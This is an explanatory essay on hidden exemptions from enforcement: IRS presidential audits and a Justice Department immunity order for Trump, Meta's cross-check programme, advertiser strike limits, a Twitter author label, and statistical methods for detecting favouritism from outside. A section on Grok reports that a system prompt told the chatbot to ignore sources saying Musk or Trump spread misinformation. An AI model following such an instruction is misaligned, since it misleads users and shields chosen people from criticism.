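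Even so, the finding matters for selection software, because the IRS uses the results of random audits to develop its scores. If an examiner overlooks a Swiss account, the return goes into the data as an honest one. A model trained on thousands of such results could give similar returns low scores. An AI model would have the same problem, and greater accuracy on the same data would only make it reproduce the examiners' mistakes more closely.

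The gap resembles the one that led Germany's Constitutional Court to void a tax on share profits, except that no American statute prevents examiners from checking. More specialists would narrow it, as would random audits that trace income into partnerships.

### The president's own return

Since 1977, the IRS's internal manual has required audits of the sitting president's and vice president's tax returns, so no employee has to decide whether to audit the president, who is their superior. The rule followed a scandal over Richard Nixon, who had paid $793 in federal income tax for 1970 on an income of more than $200,000. A congressional committee later calculated that he owed about $476,000 for his years in office.

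The House Ways and Means Committee wanted to know whether the IRS had applied the rule to Donald Trump in his first term. A statute lets the committee's chair obtain anyone's tax returns, but the Treasury refused to hand over Trump's. The dispute lasted until November 2022, when the Supreme Court allowed the committee to get them.

In its report the following month, the committee found that the IRS had opened no mandatory tax audit in Trump's first two years as president. The IRS began one on 3 April 2019, the day the committee's chair, Richard Neal, wrote to ask for the returns. It completed none before Trump left office. According to an internal memo, his return included more than 400 businesses whose profits passed through to him, and the IRS didn't have the resources to examine every issue.

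The report did not establish that anyone had ordered the IRS to spare him, although the timing looks bad. A shortage of specialists and an extremely complicated return could have caused much the same delay. They explain the failure to start less well, because opening an examination takes far less work than finishing it. Whatever the reason, nobody outside the agency knew that the rule had lapsed, because tax returns are confidential and the IRS published no record of whether it had carried out these examinations.

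Two days after the committee voted to release its findings, the House voted 222 to 201 to pass a bill that would put the rule into law and require public reports on each examination. The Senate didn't take it up, so the rule stayed in a manual that the IRS can rewrite.

### The order that "forever barred" a tax audit

Trump's next exemption from tax audits was in writing. In January 2026, a year into his second term, Trump, his sons Eric and Donald Jr., and the Trump Organization sued the IRS and the Treasury for at least $10 billion because a contractor had leaked Trump's tax records to the press. They dropped the case on 18 May, and the Justice Department announced a settlement that included a $1.776 billion "Anti-Weaponization Fund" for people who said the government had persecuted them.

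The next day the department added a one-page document to its website, signed only by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general and Trump's former defence lawyer. Michigan Public's *U.S. government to drop tax claims against Trump in broadening of IRS* reports that the document "forever barred and precluded" the government from pursuing the family and the company over their current tax examinations. The bar also covered relatives, affiliates and others. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's IRS Settlement Includes Dropping Tax Cases, Audits* (2026), it applied to investigations "known and unknown".

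The Justice Department said the document affected existing tax audits, not future ones. But its text was broader. It released claims that the government "could have" brought and mentioned all tax returns filed before it took effect. Those would include returns from Trump's first term, which the IRS was supposed to have examined under its own mandatory rule.

Werfel, who had left the IRS by then, told reporters that he knew of no case in which the agency had agreed in advance never to examine a particular person's past returns. A settlement with the IRS normally covers only the years and amounts in dispute. This dispute was over a leak, which has no bearing on whether the returns were correct.

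Trump could owe as much as $100 million in back taxes and penalties, according to Lee (2026) in *Todd Blanche Kept Trump's Tax Audit Shield*. That figure comes from reporting by the *New York Times* and ProPublica, and nobody outside the government and Trump's circle knows what he owes.

### What Judge Williams decided and what she left open

Kathleen Williams, the federal judge in Miami hearing the lawsuit, never got to review the settlement. She had asked both sides to explain by 21 May how the president could have a real dispute with agencies he controls. Trump dropped the case three days before the deadline. When senators asked Blanche why the court hadn't seen the settlement, he replied that "there is no judge", because the case was over. Thirty-five former federal judges then asked Williams to look into it anyway.

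In its *Order* (2026) of 13 July, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found that Trump had brought the case in bad faith to make a private arrangement look like a court settlement. American courts may decide only disputes between real opponents, but a president can dismiss the head of the IRS, and an executive order of February 2025 forbids government lawyers to contradict the president's view of the law.

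The government's behaviour supported her conclusion. No lawyer appeared for it in 109 days, although it had fought other people's lawsuits over the same leak, including one that lasted two years and ended with an apology and no money. It also had good defences. The law gives victims two years to sue after they discover a leak, and one of Trump's lawyers had spoken for him as a victim at the leaker's plea hearing two years and three months before he filed. The statute sets damages of $1,000 for each unauthorised disclosure, so he would have needed 10 million disclosures to reach $10 billion. IRS officials had reportedly listed such weaknesses in a 25-page memo.

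Trump's lawyers argued that dropping the case had ended Judge Williams's power over it. She answered that a court can still punish abuse of its process after a case closes, since otherwise a litigant could escape punishment just by withdrawing. She referred one of Trump's lawyers to the Florida Bar and barred another for a year from applying to appear in her district. She also prohibited both sides from citing the deal in any official proceeding as a settlement of the case.

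On the tax audits, Williams wrote that Blanche's order "directly contravenes" section 7217 of the tax code, which makes it a crime for the president and certain other officials to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Democratic senators Warren and Wyden (2026) told the Treasury and the IRS that her ruling had confirmed that the immunity was illegal.

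They went somewhat further than the judge. In a footnote, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida left open whether a private agreement between the parties was valid, including any "illegal conferral of immunity", because that question was not before it. The section 7217 argument also has a gap that her ruling doesn't discuss. The section's list of covered officials leaves out the attorney general, so someone relying on it would probably have to show that Trump or another covered official had asked for the immunity, not merely that Blanche had granted it.

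A second objection applies regardless of who asked. In Bloomberg Government's *Former IRS, DOJ Officials Decry Trump's 'Collusive' Tax Deal* (2026), former tax officials argue that the Justice Department had no statutory authority to release Trump's tax liability. The tax code lets the attorney general settle a tax case once the IRS has referred it to the department. It is unclear whether a lawsuit about a leak counts as a referral of every return the plaintiff has filed.

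Trump's lawyers answered both points by arguing that Justice Department officials had broad authority to make the agreement even without a lawsuit, according to *Judge Rules Trump IRS Immunity Deal Has No 'Basis in Law'* (Larson and Tillman, 2026). If they are right, the immunity may survive the finding that the lawsuit was a sham. Otherwise, Trump can no longer cite the only thing that gave the agreement any appearance of authority, which was the lawsuit.

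### The narrower immunity and the appeal

On 30 July the Senate Finance Committee voted 14 to 13 to reject a Democratic attempt to block the immunity, according to Raw Story's *Republicans strangle bill to block Trump's IRS immunity deal* (2026). Blanche, whom Trump had nominated as attorney general, then needed the votes of two reluctant Republican senators. To secure them, he formally rescinded the fund and limited the immunity to Trump, the two sons and the company, according to Hussein's *As Blanche's path to confirmation is cleared, Trump's tax audit immunity remains* (2026). Hussein reports that he also said the immunity applied only to claims open at the time of the settlement, so the IRS could examine future returns.

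In Chief Justice Herbert's terms, the change made the immunity more like a pardon for past acts than a dispensation for future ones. That makes it less dangerous, since Trump gets no licence to underpay from now on, but the immunity still has no legal basis.

Trump appealed against the sanctions at the end of July, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Trump Appeals Ruling Against His IRS Audit Immunity Deal*. He also asked for a stay to suspend them during the appeal. The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants, quotes his argument that the sanctions were "an unconstitutional speech restraint" and would damage lawyers' careers. Williams refused the stay. Law&Crime reports that his lawyers then told the appeals court that she had committed an "extraordinary abuse of its sanctions power" and that a stay would harm no one.

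The speech argument deserves some attention because courts often punish lawyers for what they file but rarely forbid a party to mention a document in any official proceeding anywhere. This order forbids citing the document only as evidence of a settlement in that case.

The appeals court refused the stay on 29 September, as Gardenswartz (2026) reports in *Appeals court rejects bid to block sanctions tied to Trump's $1.8B IRS*. The refusal left the sanctions in force but did not decide the appeal. The government has since urged the court to reverse Williams's order, calling it unsupportable, according to Law360's *Gov't Urges 11th Circ. To Lift Sanctions Over Trump-IRS Deal*. The IRS and the Treasury, the agencies that Trump sued, are therefore on his side in the appeal. This fits Williams's finding that they were never opponents, though it doesn't make their legal arguments wrong.

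The legal commentator Litman (2026), in *Eleventh Circuit Smacks Down Trump's Bid to Block Sanctions in IRS Case*, expects Williams to go on to examine the legality of the whole arrangement, but Williams's footnote suggests she may not see that as her task. A lawsuit in Virginia addresses the arrangement's legality more directly. A former prosecutor, the city of New Haven and several organisations filed it against the fund in May. In August the union for IRS workers joined, and the plaintiffs added the immunity to their complaint. The union argues that the deal forces employees to choose between a political order and the law, according to the Associated Press article *Union representing IRS workers asks judge to block Trump tax audit immunity*.

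At a September hearing, the judge there seemed unlikely to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Judge Questions Whether 'Lawfare' Fund Fight Is Really Moot*. Thomson Reuters' *Judge Orders DOJ to Produce Discovery in Anti-Weaponization Fund Case* reports that the court has also ordered the Justice Department to hand over evidence. It is harder to say whether these plaintiffs have standing to challenge someone else's tax treatment.

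The immunity was still in effect in mid-November, according to *Trump Family SHIELDED From IRS Audits Despite Judge SHREDDING The Deal* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter. Delay helps Trump even if he eventually loses, because the IRS usually has only three years from the filing of a return to charge more tax, or six if the taxpayer left out a large part of their income. Fraud has no time limit, but the government has to prove it. A court could declare the immunity void too late for the IRS to charge more tax on some of the returns.

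### The same exemption without a document

The Justice Department published Blanche's order, so it is not a hidden exemption. Because its opponents could read it, Williams could compare its wording with a statute, senators could bargain over who it covered, and the IRS workers' union could point to an instruction that its members might have to follow. Even so, six months after Blanche signed the order, no court had ruled on whether the immunity was valid.

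An official who wanted the same result quietly could have changed a selection setting. Suppose the IRS's software subtracted points from any return with income from more than 300 businesses. Very few people file such returns, but Trump's included more than 400 businesses in his first term. The setting would contain no names, and the official could justify it with a plausible memo saying that these returns take too many staff hours to examine. There would have been no settlement for the former judges to complain about and no order for the union to challenge.

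Section 7217 offers some protection, because it requires IRS employees to report any forbidden request to the Treasury's inspector general for tax. But a programmer told only to save staff time has received no request about a particular taxpayer, so has nothing to report. To find this exemption, the inspector general would need a record of every change to the selection rules, with the reason given and a list of the returns whose scores it lowered. The inspector general could then see how few taxpayers benefited and ask whether the person who requested the change knew who they were.

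## Exemptions in content moderation

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, writes the rules for removing posts on both. It can therefore make exceptions without asking a legislature, much as FTX could exempt Alameda from its own rule on borrowing. Meta repeatedly said that the same policies applied to all users, but a programme called cross-check gave chosen users a slower and more forgiving process.

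The fullest account of that programme is the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022. Meta funds the board as an independent check on its content decisions. The board can overrule Meta on a particular post, but its policy advice isn't binding.

### What happened to a flagged post

Meta told the board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Even if 99% were correct, it would make a million mistakes a day. Cross-check was Meta's way of catching the mistakes it most wanted to avoid. It began in 2013 and for years worked only from lists of accounts, pages and groups. The table shows what cross-check did in 2022 after software or a reviewer had decided that a post broke a rule.

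| | Ordinary user | Listed user |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the first decision | Meta usually removes the post or covers it with a warning | The post stays up, and people can still like and share it |
| Second look | Only if software ranks the post as a high priority and a reviewer has time | Always, by a regional team that knows the language |
| If no reviewer gets to it | The post comes down after two to four days | The post stays up until a reviewer gets to it |
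| Who can order removal | Software or an ordinary reviewer | Only the Early Response Team, or people above it |
| Further review | Rare | Policy experts, lawyers and public relations staff, and occasionally Meta's top executives |

Ordinary users had no second look of this kind until Meta began to introduce one in 2021.

A listed user's post could go through five reviews, including the first, and the process ended as soon as one reviewer cleared it. Suppose the first review correctly finds that a post breaks the rules, and each later reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing it. With two more reviews, the post has a 1 − 0.9², or 19%, chance of staying up. With four more, the chance is 34%. Nobody has published the real error rates, and reviewers who can see each other's conclusions may not err independently. But the extra reviews could only help the user, because Meta did not send posts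 that passed the first check through the same process.

The Early Response Team could also leave up a post that broke a rule if it thought the post was newsworthy or the rule wasn't meant to cover it. Cross-check sent only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had marked for enforcement to reviewers with such powers. The Oversight Board therefore called it misleading to say that the same policies applied to all users.

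Meta's target for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the violation might be, but the average time to a final decision was more than five days. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One decision took 222 days. Meta told the board that most people who see a post see it soon after it is published, so a removal after 12 days comes too late to prevent most of the harm.

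### Who was on the lists

Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* says that its cross-check lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities in October 2021. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* says that leaked documents showed millions of accounts in the programme. The two figures may measure different things, and Meta was reorganising the lists at the time.

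Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add a name to the company's cross-check list. Meta then limited that ability to a designated group, but two years later a single employee could still add someone without review.

The lists included politicians, news organisations, celebrities, human rights defenders and "advertisers of high value", whom Meta says it listed partly to protect revenue. Meta based someone's level of protection partly on how senior an executive would have to deal with the complaint if it made a mistake. The highest rating went to people whose complaints might reach the chief executive or the chief operating officer.

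Meta had a dedicated team to make sure eligible government officials were on the lists, and businesses could qualify by spending enough. It had no comparable system for finding journalists or dissidents who needed protection, and relied on regional staff to think of them. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the posts that went through the listed users' process. Meta also earned about 12 times as much per user there as in Asia and the Pacific.

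When a state asked Meta to remove a post, specialised teams could act immediately, even if the user was on a cross-check list. Cross-check might therefore help a dissident whose main opponent was the state less than a singer whose opponents were internet trolls.

### The Neymar post

In 2019 the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent, which Meta's rules clearly prohibited. According to an internal review reported by the Guardian and quoted by the Oversight Board, people viewed the video 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed it more than a day later. Meta blamed a backlog. Its system was meant to prioritize the most serious violations, and the board found it hard to understand why it had not prioritized such a post from an account with more than 100 million followers.

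The delay gave Neymar's post an audience that an ordinary user's post would probably not have had. Meta also removed only the content, although it told the board that the normal penalty would have been to disable his account. It later signed a deal for Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook. The deal doesn't show that Meta was lenient for business reasons, although that is an obvious suspicion.

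Cross-check did not promote anybody's posts. It prevented mistaken enforcement against posts that broke no rule, which exempted nobody, but it also suspended the rules for posts that did break them until the review ended. The board said that delays of weeks had the effect of "functionally exempting" listed users. Neymar's escape from the normal account penalty was a full exemption that didn't expire when the review ended.

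### What Meta had told the board

The board first heard about cross-check in 2021, when it was reviewing Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. Facebook, as Meta was then called, had not mentioned the programme in its submission and described it only after the board asked whether Trump's account had been treated differently. In its decision that May, the board asked the company to explain cross-check and publish its error rates. Facebook replied that it used the programme for only "a small number of decisions". It later admitted that this phrase could mislead.

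In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published articles based on documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken from Facebook. According to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program*, people already knew that the cross-check programme existed but were shocked by its scale. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes the Journal's account of a confidential internal review from 2019, which called the favouritism "not publicly defensible" and said that the people who benefited could "violate our standards without any consequences". The Journal also reported that some of them had 24 hours to edit or delete an offending post before they faced a penalty.

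The board then said that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming", and the company asked it for a formal opinion. Meta fully answered 58 of the board's 74 questions, partly answered 11 and left five unanswered. It refused to give the board the list, citing its legal duties on users' privacy, although the board had legal advice that Meta could have disclosed more. Nearly five months after the board's first request, Meta supplied a version without names. A quarter of the Instagram accounts on it had no country or language selected, and Meta classed them as neither civic figures nor business partners, so the board learned little about them.

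By then, the existence of cross-check was known, but which individuals benefited from it was still hidden. The board could examine the procedure and the averages, but it couldn't compare a minister's posts with those of an opposition candidate in the same country.

### The other list

The board also learned about a simpler exemption, an allowlist in the strict sense, which Meta calls a "technical correction". Before Meta's systems checked whether a flagged post qualified for cross-check, they checked whether its author had a correction for that particular violation. If so, they cancelled the penalty and the post stayed up without further review. Corrections blocked about a thousand penalties a day.

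These corrections can have an innocent purpose. A news publisher may post so often that software mistakes it for a spammer, and it would be unreasonable to make the publisher appeal every day. Meta said that the corrections mostly concerned spam, fake activity and impersonation, and that only four types were active in September 2022. A correction for spam did not protect its holder against a finding of hate speech.

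But Meta admitted that its earlier controls had been poor. Different teams had given the same account different corrections, which together protected some accounts from a wide range of penalties. Meta said nobody had intended this. If so, these accounts had a broad exemption that no employee had decided to grant, and an examiner who looked at only one team's list would have seen a narrow, reasonable exception.

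### The case for a second look

Meta built cross-check to prevent over-enforcement, meaning action against posts that break no rule, according to a later update to its *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). Over-enforcement is a real problem. If a reporter in a war zone films fighters from a banned group, software that recognises their flag can delete the video as terrorist propaganda. A government's supporters can report a dissident's posts by the thousand until one comes down. Meta can't have an expert look at every post, so it makes sense to assign experts where a mistake would do the most damage. Wrongly deleting a health ministry's post during an epidemic, for example, does more damage than wrongly deleting a holiday photograph.

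Meta could also argue that cross-check prevents wrongful removals. Over different periods within about a year, reviewers found that between 30% and 90% of the listed users' flagged posts were allowed. Meta also says that its reviewers apply the same standards to everyone, so cross-check changes only how carefully they apply them.

The Oversight Board agreed that Meta needed a way to prevent mistakes and that some users deserved extra protection. It objected that Meta emphasised the journalists and community leaders in the programme but had built it mainly around people who could hurt the business. At least 70% of the flagged posts broke the rules and had stayed up during the review.

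The board also rejected the overturn rate as a measure of success. The rate measures how often later reviewers disagreed with the first decision, but those reviewers may have been wrong or reluctant to upset someone important. Meta gave the board no evidence that it had checked whether cross-check's decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Meta could have tested this by asking reviewers to reassess a sample of posts without seeing who wrote them.

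When software selected ordinary users' posts for a second review, Meta's reviewers cleared 70% to 80% of them. But many posts in that queue never reached a reviewer, and Meta removed them when their time ran out. Listed users' posts took priority with the same reviewers. Meta was therefore probably deleting many permissible posts by ordinary users while its staff reviewed posts by celebrities, some of which broke the rules.

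The board suggested that, instead of leaving everything up during a review, Meta could hide serious violations behind a notice or show doubtful posts to fewer people until reviewers had decided. This would have protected the journalist from a permanent mistake without giving Neymar an audience of millions. It would still have delayed the journalist, which matters in breaking news, so the board reserved the strongest measures for the most serious violations.

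### What Meta accepted, and where cross-check stands in 2026

The board made 32 recommendations. In its published response, Meta accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, said it would look into one, and refused five.

Meta agreed to clear the backlog, to limit technical corrections and not apply them to the most serious violations, and to look for exemptions left in place by accident. It also said it already removed some extremely serious content before the extra reviews were finished, whereas the Oversight Board's opinion had described listed users' posts as staying up throughout.

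Meta refused to mark the accounts of listed politicians, businesses and media organisations, or to tell people who reported a post that its author received special treatment. It argued that a public mark would attract hackers and encourage listed users to exploit their position. The board had anticipated the objection about hackers and thought better account security could deal with it, especially as many people already assumed famous accounts were on the list. Meta also refused to let users apply for protection or to require listed users to make an extra promise to follow the rules.

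The fifth refusal matters most to an outside examiner. The board wanted Meta to publish the total number of views that rule-breaking posts received while they awaited review. That number would directly measure the programme's harm without identifying anyone. Meta replied that it already reported how common harmful content was across its services, but a post with 56 million views hardly changes an average taken over billions of posts.

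Meta's response on two other points was also "in part", but it disagreed with much of what the board wanted. The board wanted two employees from different teams to approve each new name. Meta said this would take too many people away from urgent work, and offered yearly reviews and quality checks instead. It also declined to remove users from the lists solely because they often broke the rules.

Cross-check still exists under Meta's broader heading of "mistake prevention", and its list-based part is now called Sensitive Entity Secondary Review. Turner (2025) says in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta consulted the board in March 2025 about extending cross-check to more users. The Oversight Board credits Meta with clearing the backlogs and cutting the list of enforcement exemptions by more than half.

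Meta published its next progress report on 19 March 2026, and Turner (2026) summarises it in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. In the appendix, Meta says it is still expanding cross-check. It has finished a system that sends some listed users for early reassessment if they often break the rules. Specialists from outside the teams that usually choose which politicians and officials to list are checking those entries.

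Meta has fallen behind on other promises. In its first response, it partly accepted the recommendation to separate people listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons, but by March 2026 it was only "assessing feasibility". It had not published detailed criteria for inclusion or the programme's main statistics, more than three years after the board asked for them. It says it now collects the statistics and is checking that they are reliable.

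The advantage of being listed may also be shrinking. Meta describes a company-wide shift from automated detection towards relying on users' reports. If its software flags fewer ordinary users' posts, being spared immediate removal is less of an advantage, though nobody outside Meta can tell how much less without the missing statistics.

### Advertisers with hundreds of strikes

Advertisers are subject to separate rules, and the financial motive for exemptions is easier to see. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (2025) drew on internal documents from 2021 to 2025. According to one, Meta would block a small advertiser only after it had been flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. According to others, some big spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

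The comparison isn't exact, because a strike against a big advertiser might be for something less serious than fraud, and a company that runs 100,000 advertisements will collect more strikes than one that runs ten. A fair test would compare strikes per thousand advertisements for the same offence. Still, a limit that rises with spending is an exemption from the rule on repeat offenders, whether or not the advertisements get extra visibility.

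Reuters also reported that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. A limit like this protects big spenders without naming them. Banning an advertiser who spends $10 million would use up 7% of the limit, while banning a thousand who spend $1,000 each would use less than 1%, so managers who wanted to stop as many fraudsters as possible would start with the small ones.

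Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective and distorted picture. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue forecast and was not a hard limit, and that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Such a fall wouldn't settle the point about strikes, because a company can reduce fraud overall and still be lenient with its best customers.

### A label for Elon Musk

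On 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter (now X) published part of the code that chose posts for users' feeds. Readers quickly found that the code labelled each post according to its author. One label was "author_is_elon", and others marked Democrats, Republicans and "power users".

Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to measure how changes to the system affected different groups. Musk said he hadn't known about the labels and that they shouldn't be there, and the company deleted them from the published code the same day. The code Twitter released is consistent with the engineers' explanation, but it didn't include the trained models that did much of the ranking, so readers couldn't rule out other uses.

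Even a label used only for measurement can affect what people see. Suppose engineers test a change that makes the feed better for most users but cuts Musk's audience by 20%. If a dashboard shows them that number, they may drop the change because he owns the company. No line of code would favour him, so the evidence would be in the engineers' records of rejected changes.

The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton had made a stronger allegation that February. They reported that Twitter's engineers multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000 and let them bypass the filters that applied to everyone else's. The engineers reportedly did this after a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl got more views than Musk's. Musk called the report bogus.

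The label is not evidence of an exemption. If the report is right, the multiplier mainly gave extra visibility, and Twitter had no rule that every user should reach an equal audience. Bypassing the filters would be closer to an exemption if they enforced a rule, such as a limit on spam, rather than just picking the most interesting posts.

### The instruction to Grok

In February 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot of Musk's AI company xAI, who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok displayed some of its reasoning, which included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". This instruction was part of the system prompt, the operator's written directions to the model.

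Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said Musk had not been involved, and that xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out. He also said the episode proved that the company's openness worked, because users could see the prompt.

The explanation is plausible, because the wording was crude and anyone planning a lasting bias would probably have hidden it better. It is also worrying, because it means one employee could change what Grok told millions of people about the company's owner. In May 2025 another unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review only after this second incident.

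The instruction hid criticism of Musk and Trump. It did not exempt anyone from a rule, because Grok was answering questions and had no power to punish either man, and it did not give their posts extra visibility. The same instruction would create an exemption if an operator gave it to a model that decided which posts to label as misinformation, because the model would have to disregard the evidence against two particular people.

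### Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act

European Union law now limits a platform's freedom to apply its own terms unevenly. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to other online services since February 2024. Its first paragraph requires a service to explain in its terms how it restricts users' content, including how it uses software and human review. Its fourth paragraph requires the service to apply those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to the rights and legitimate interests of everyone involved. The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

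Lawyers have mostly discussed Article 14(4) as a protection for people whose posts a platform removes. It less clearly covers someone whose post the platform leaves up. A platform could argue that the paragraph governs how it imposes restrictions, and that it has imposed none on a listed user. It could add that regard for free expression requires an extra review before it deletes a journalist's work.

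The better reading seems to be that it covers favouritism too. A company that enforces a rule against intimate images on everyone except its business partners isn't applying that rule objectively, and the person in Neymar's video was surely among the parties involved. The Act's preamble, which says services should apply their restrictions in a non-arbitrary and non-discriminatory way, supports this reading. Courts can use a preamble to interpret a law, but it creates no duty by itself.

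On this reading, Article 14(4) would not forbid lists altogether. Meta could defend a list of war reporters whose posts its software often misjudges, because the reason for the list fits the purpose of the rules. It would have more trouble defending the listing of people based on how much they spent on advertising, or a 12-day delay for a post that reviewers could have hidden in the meantime.

No decision up to late 2026 appears to have tested Article 14(4) on privileged accounts. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks, a defective archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data, not for lenient treatment of particular users. A case would need evidence that a platform had treated comparable posts differently, and most of that evidence is in the platform's own records. The Act gives researchers and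 auditors some access to such records and lets users complain about a platform's decisions, but it doesn't require a platform to tell anyone that the author of an offending post is on an exemption list.

European law also gives some users a privilege. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required very large platforms to tell recognised media outlets why they plan to restrict their content for breaking the platform's terms, and normally to give them 24 hours to reply before doing so. There are exceptions, including for some illegal content. The reply period resembles the 24 hours that Facebook reportedly gave its favoured users, but legislators debated the Act in public, and its criteria for who qualifies are published.

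## Testing a system from outside

A journalist who can't open the invented city's records or software can still compare what drivers did with what happened to them. If she can learn from a public register or a records request which of the 1,000,000 cars got a fine last year, her chance of detecting the 500 skipped cars depends mostly on how she chooses the cars to check.

### Random cars and named officials

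If she picks cars at random, each pick has a 0.05% chance (500 in 1,000,000) of being a skipped car. The chance that 1,000 picks include no skipped cars is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%, so she has only a 39% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, she needs to pick n cars, where 0.9995ⁿ is no more than 0.05. That gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9995, or about 5,990 cars.

She still couldn't tell which cars were being skipped. A sample of 5,990 would contain about three skipped cars and about 5,388 ordinary cars that also went the year without a fine. Watching one suspicious car for longer adds evidence very slowly. An ordinary car has a 5.2% chance of going 28 years without a fine (0.9²⁸), so even then luck would still be a plausible explanation.

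A list of names works much better. Suppose she writes down 40 councillors and senior officials and finds that none of them got a fine last year. If the city treated them like everyone else, the chance of that would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Forty cars tell her more than 5,990 did, because she has guessed who benefits. (The 1.5% is not the chance that the city is innocent, which also depends on how likely a secret list was in the first place.)

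She has to choose the names before she looks at the fines. If she checked 50 separate groups of 40 people and reported any with no fines, she would have about a 53% chance of finding at least one by luck (1 − (1 − 0.0148)⁵⁰). Her guess about who is exempt also has to be nearly right. If the city skips only 20 of her 40 officials, she should expect two fines instead of four, and 40 cars with no exemption would have two fines or fewer about 22% of the time.

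The bigger weakness is the assumed 10% chance of a fine each year. Officials may live near the town hall or take the train. If their real chance is 5% a year, the chance that none of the 40 gets a fine is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and the same result no longer looks very suspicious. A second year without fines would lower that to 0.95⁸⁰, or 1.7%. But she can't tell whether 10%, 5% or 1% is right unless she looks at comparators.

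### Comparing people in the same position

A matched comparison compares the suspected beneficiaries with similar people. The journalist could choose 400 residents who own similar cars, live in the same streets and work near the town hall, so that she no longer has to guess how much the officials drive. Suppose the city fined 40 of these residents and none of the 40 officials. If influence made no difference, the 40 fined cars would be a random draw from all 440. The chance that none belonged to an official would be 400/440 × 399/439 × 398/438 and so on for 40 terms, or about 1.8%. If the city had fined only 20 of the residents, the chance would be about 14%.

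A researcher can match officials with their neighbours only on traits she can observe. Officials may drive more carefully because a speeding fine would embarrass them. Researchers therefore look for cases in which influence was determined by chance.

Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, studied companies that had donated to candidates for the US Congress between 1980 and 2010. They used only races that the winner took by less than five percentage points. Luck plays a large part in such close races, so companies that backed the winners should otherwise resemble those that backed the losers. Many companies had backed several candidates, so the researchers measured what share of each company's candidates won. They then looked at how the Environmental Protection Agency enforced the Clean Air Act against each company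 in the following year.

Companies with more winners polluted about as much as the others, and the agency investigated them about as often, but they received fewer penalties and paid less. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of winners was associated with about 4.4% lower total penalties. The effect was stronger when the politician had seniority or sat on a committee that dealt with the environment or the agency's funding.

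This is good evidence of favouritism late in the process, where the agency has the most room for judgement. A checker who had compared only the number of investigations would have found nothing wrong. But the method can't show which companies got favours, or that any politician asked for one. An average effect of 4.4% could come from small leniencies towards many companies or large ones towards a few.

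Many comparisons go wrong earlier, because they include only people the enforcer had already caught. *Politically connected firms face softer penalties for bribery* (Doherty, 2026) reports on Kaishu Wu's study of 151 American cases over 25 years, in which politically connected companies paid less for equally serious misconduct. If the authorities also chose not to open cases against some connected companies, the data would omit them, and the real advantage would be larger than the study found.

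Enforcement records leave out the people nobody stopped, so a checker needs an independent record of who broke the rule. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used phone location data from drivers working for the ride-hailing company Lyft. They calculated the speeds of 222,838 drivers in Florida and matched them to police records of speeding tickets. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and paid 23% to 34% more in fines. The researchers found no difference in accidents or repeat offences that could explain this.

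In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers explain why it would not have been enough to study only stopped drivers. If officers stop minority drivers at any speed but only the fastest white drivers, the two groups of stopped drivers are not comparable. The researchers suggest using speed cameras to reduce selective enforcement. The journalist could test the cameras with the same design, but because few councillors drive for Lyft, their speeds would have to come from another source, perhaps an insurer that puts tracking devices in its customers' cars.

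### Planting a violation

A checker can also arrange a breach, so that nobody has to estimate how often the driver speeds. Suppose a working camera leads to fines for 80% of speeding cars and misses the rest because of glare or unreadable plates. If a councillor's car speeds past three times, the chance that it escapes a fine every time by accident is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Those three passes are stronger evidence than a year of records for 40 officials. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but a muddy plate would fail every time, so an ordinary car should make the same passes for comparison.

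Fried, Lagunes and Venkataramani (2010), in *Corruption and Inequality at the Crossroad*, ran a similar test on human police in Mexico City. They hired four men of about 30. Two drove newer, expensive cars and dressed and spoke like upper-class men, while the other two drove older, cheaper cars and seemed poorer. All four made the same illegal left turns, in random order, at junctions where traffic police usually stood. If an officer stopped them, they said they hadn't known the turn was illegal and let the officer decide what to do.

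| | Richer drivers | Poorer drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with police | 27 | 15 |
| Officer did not stop the driver | 14 | 7 |
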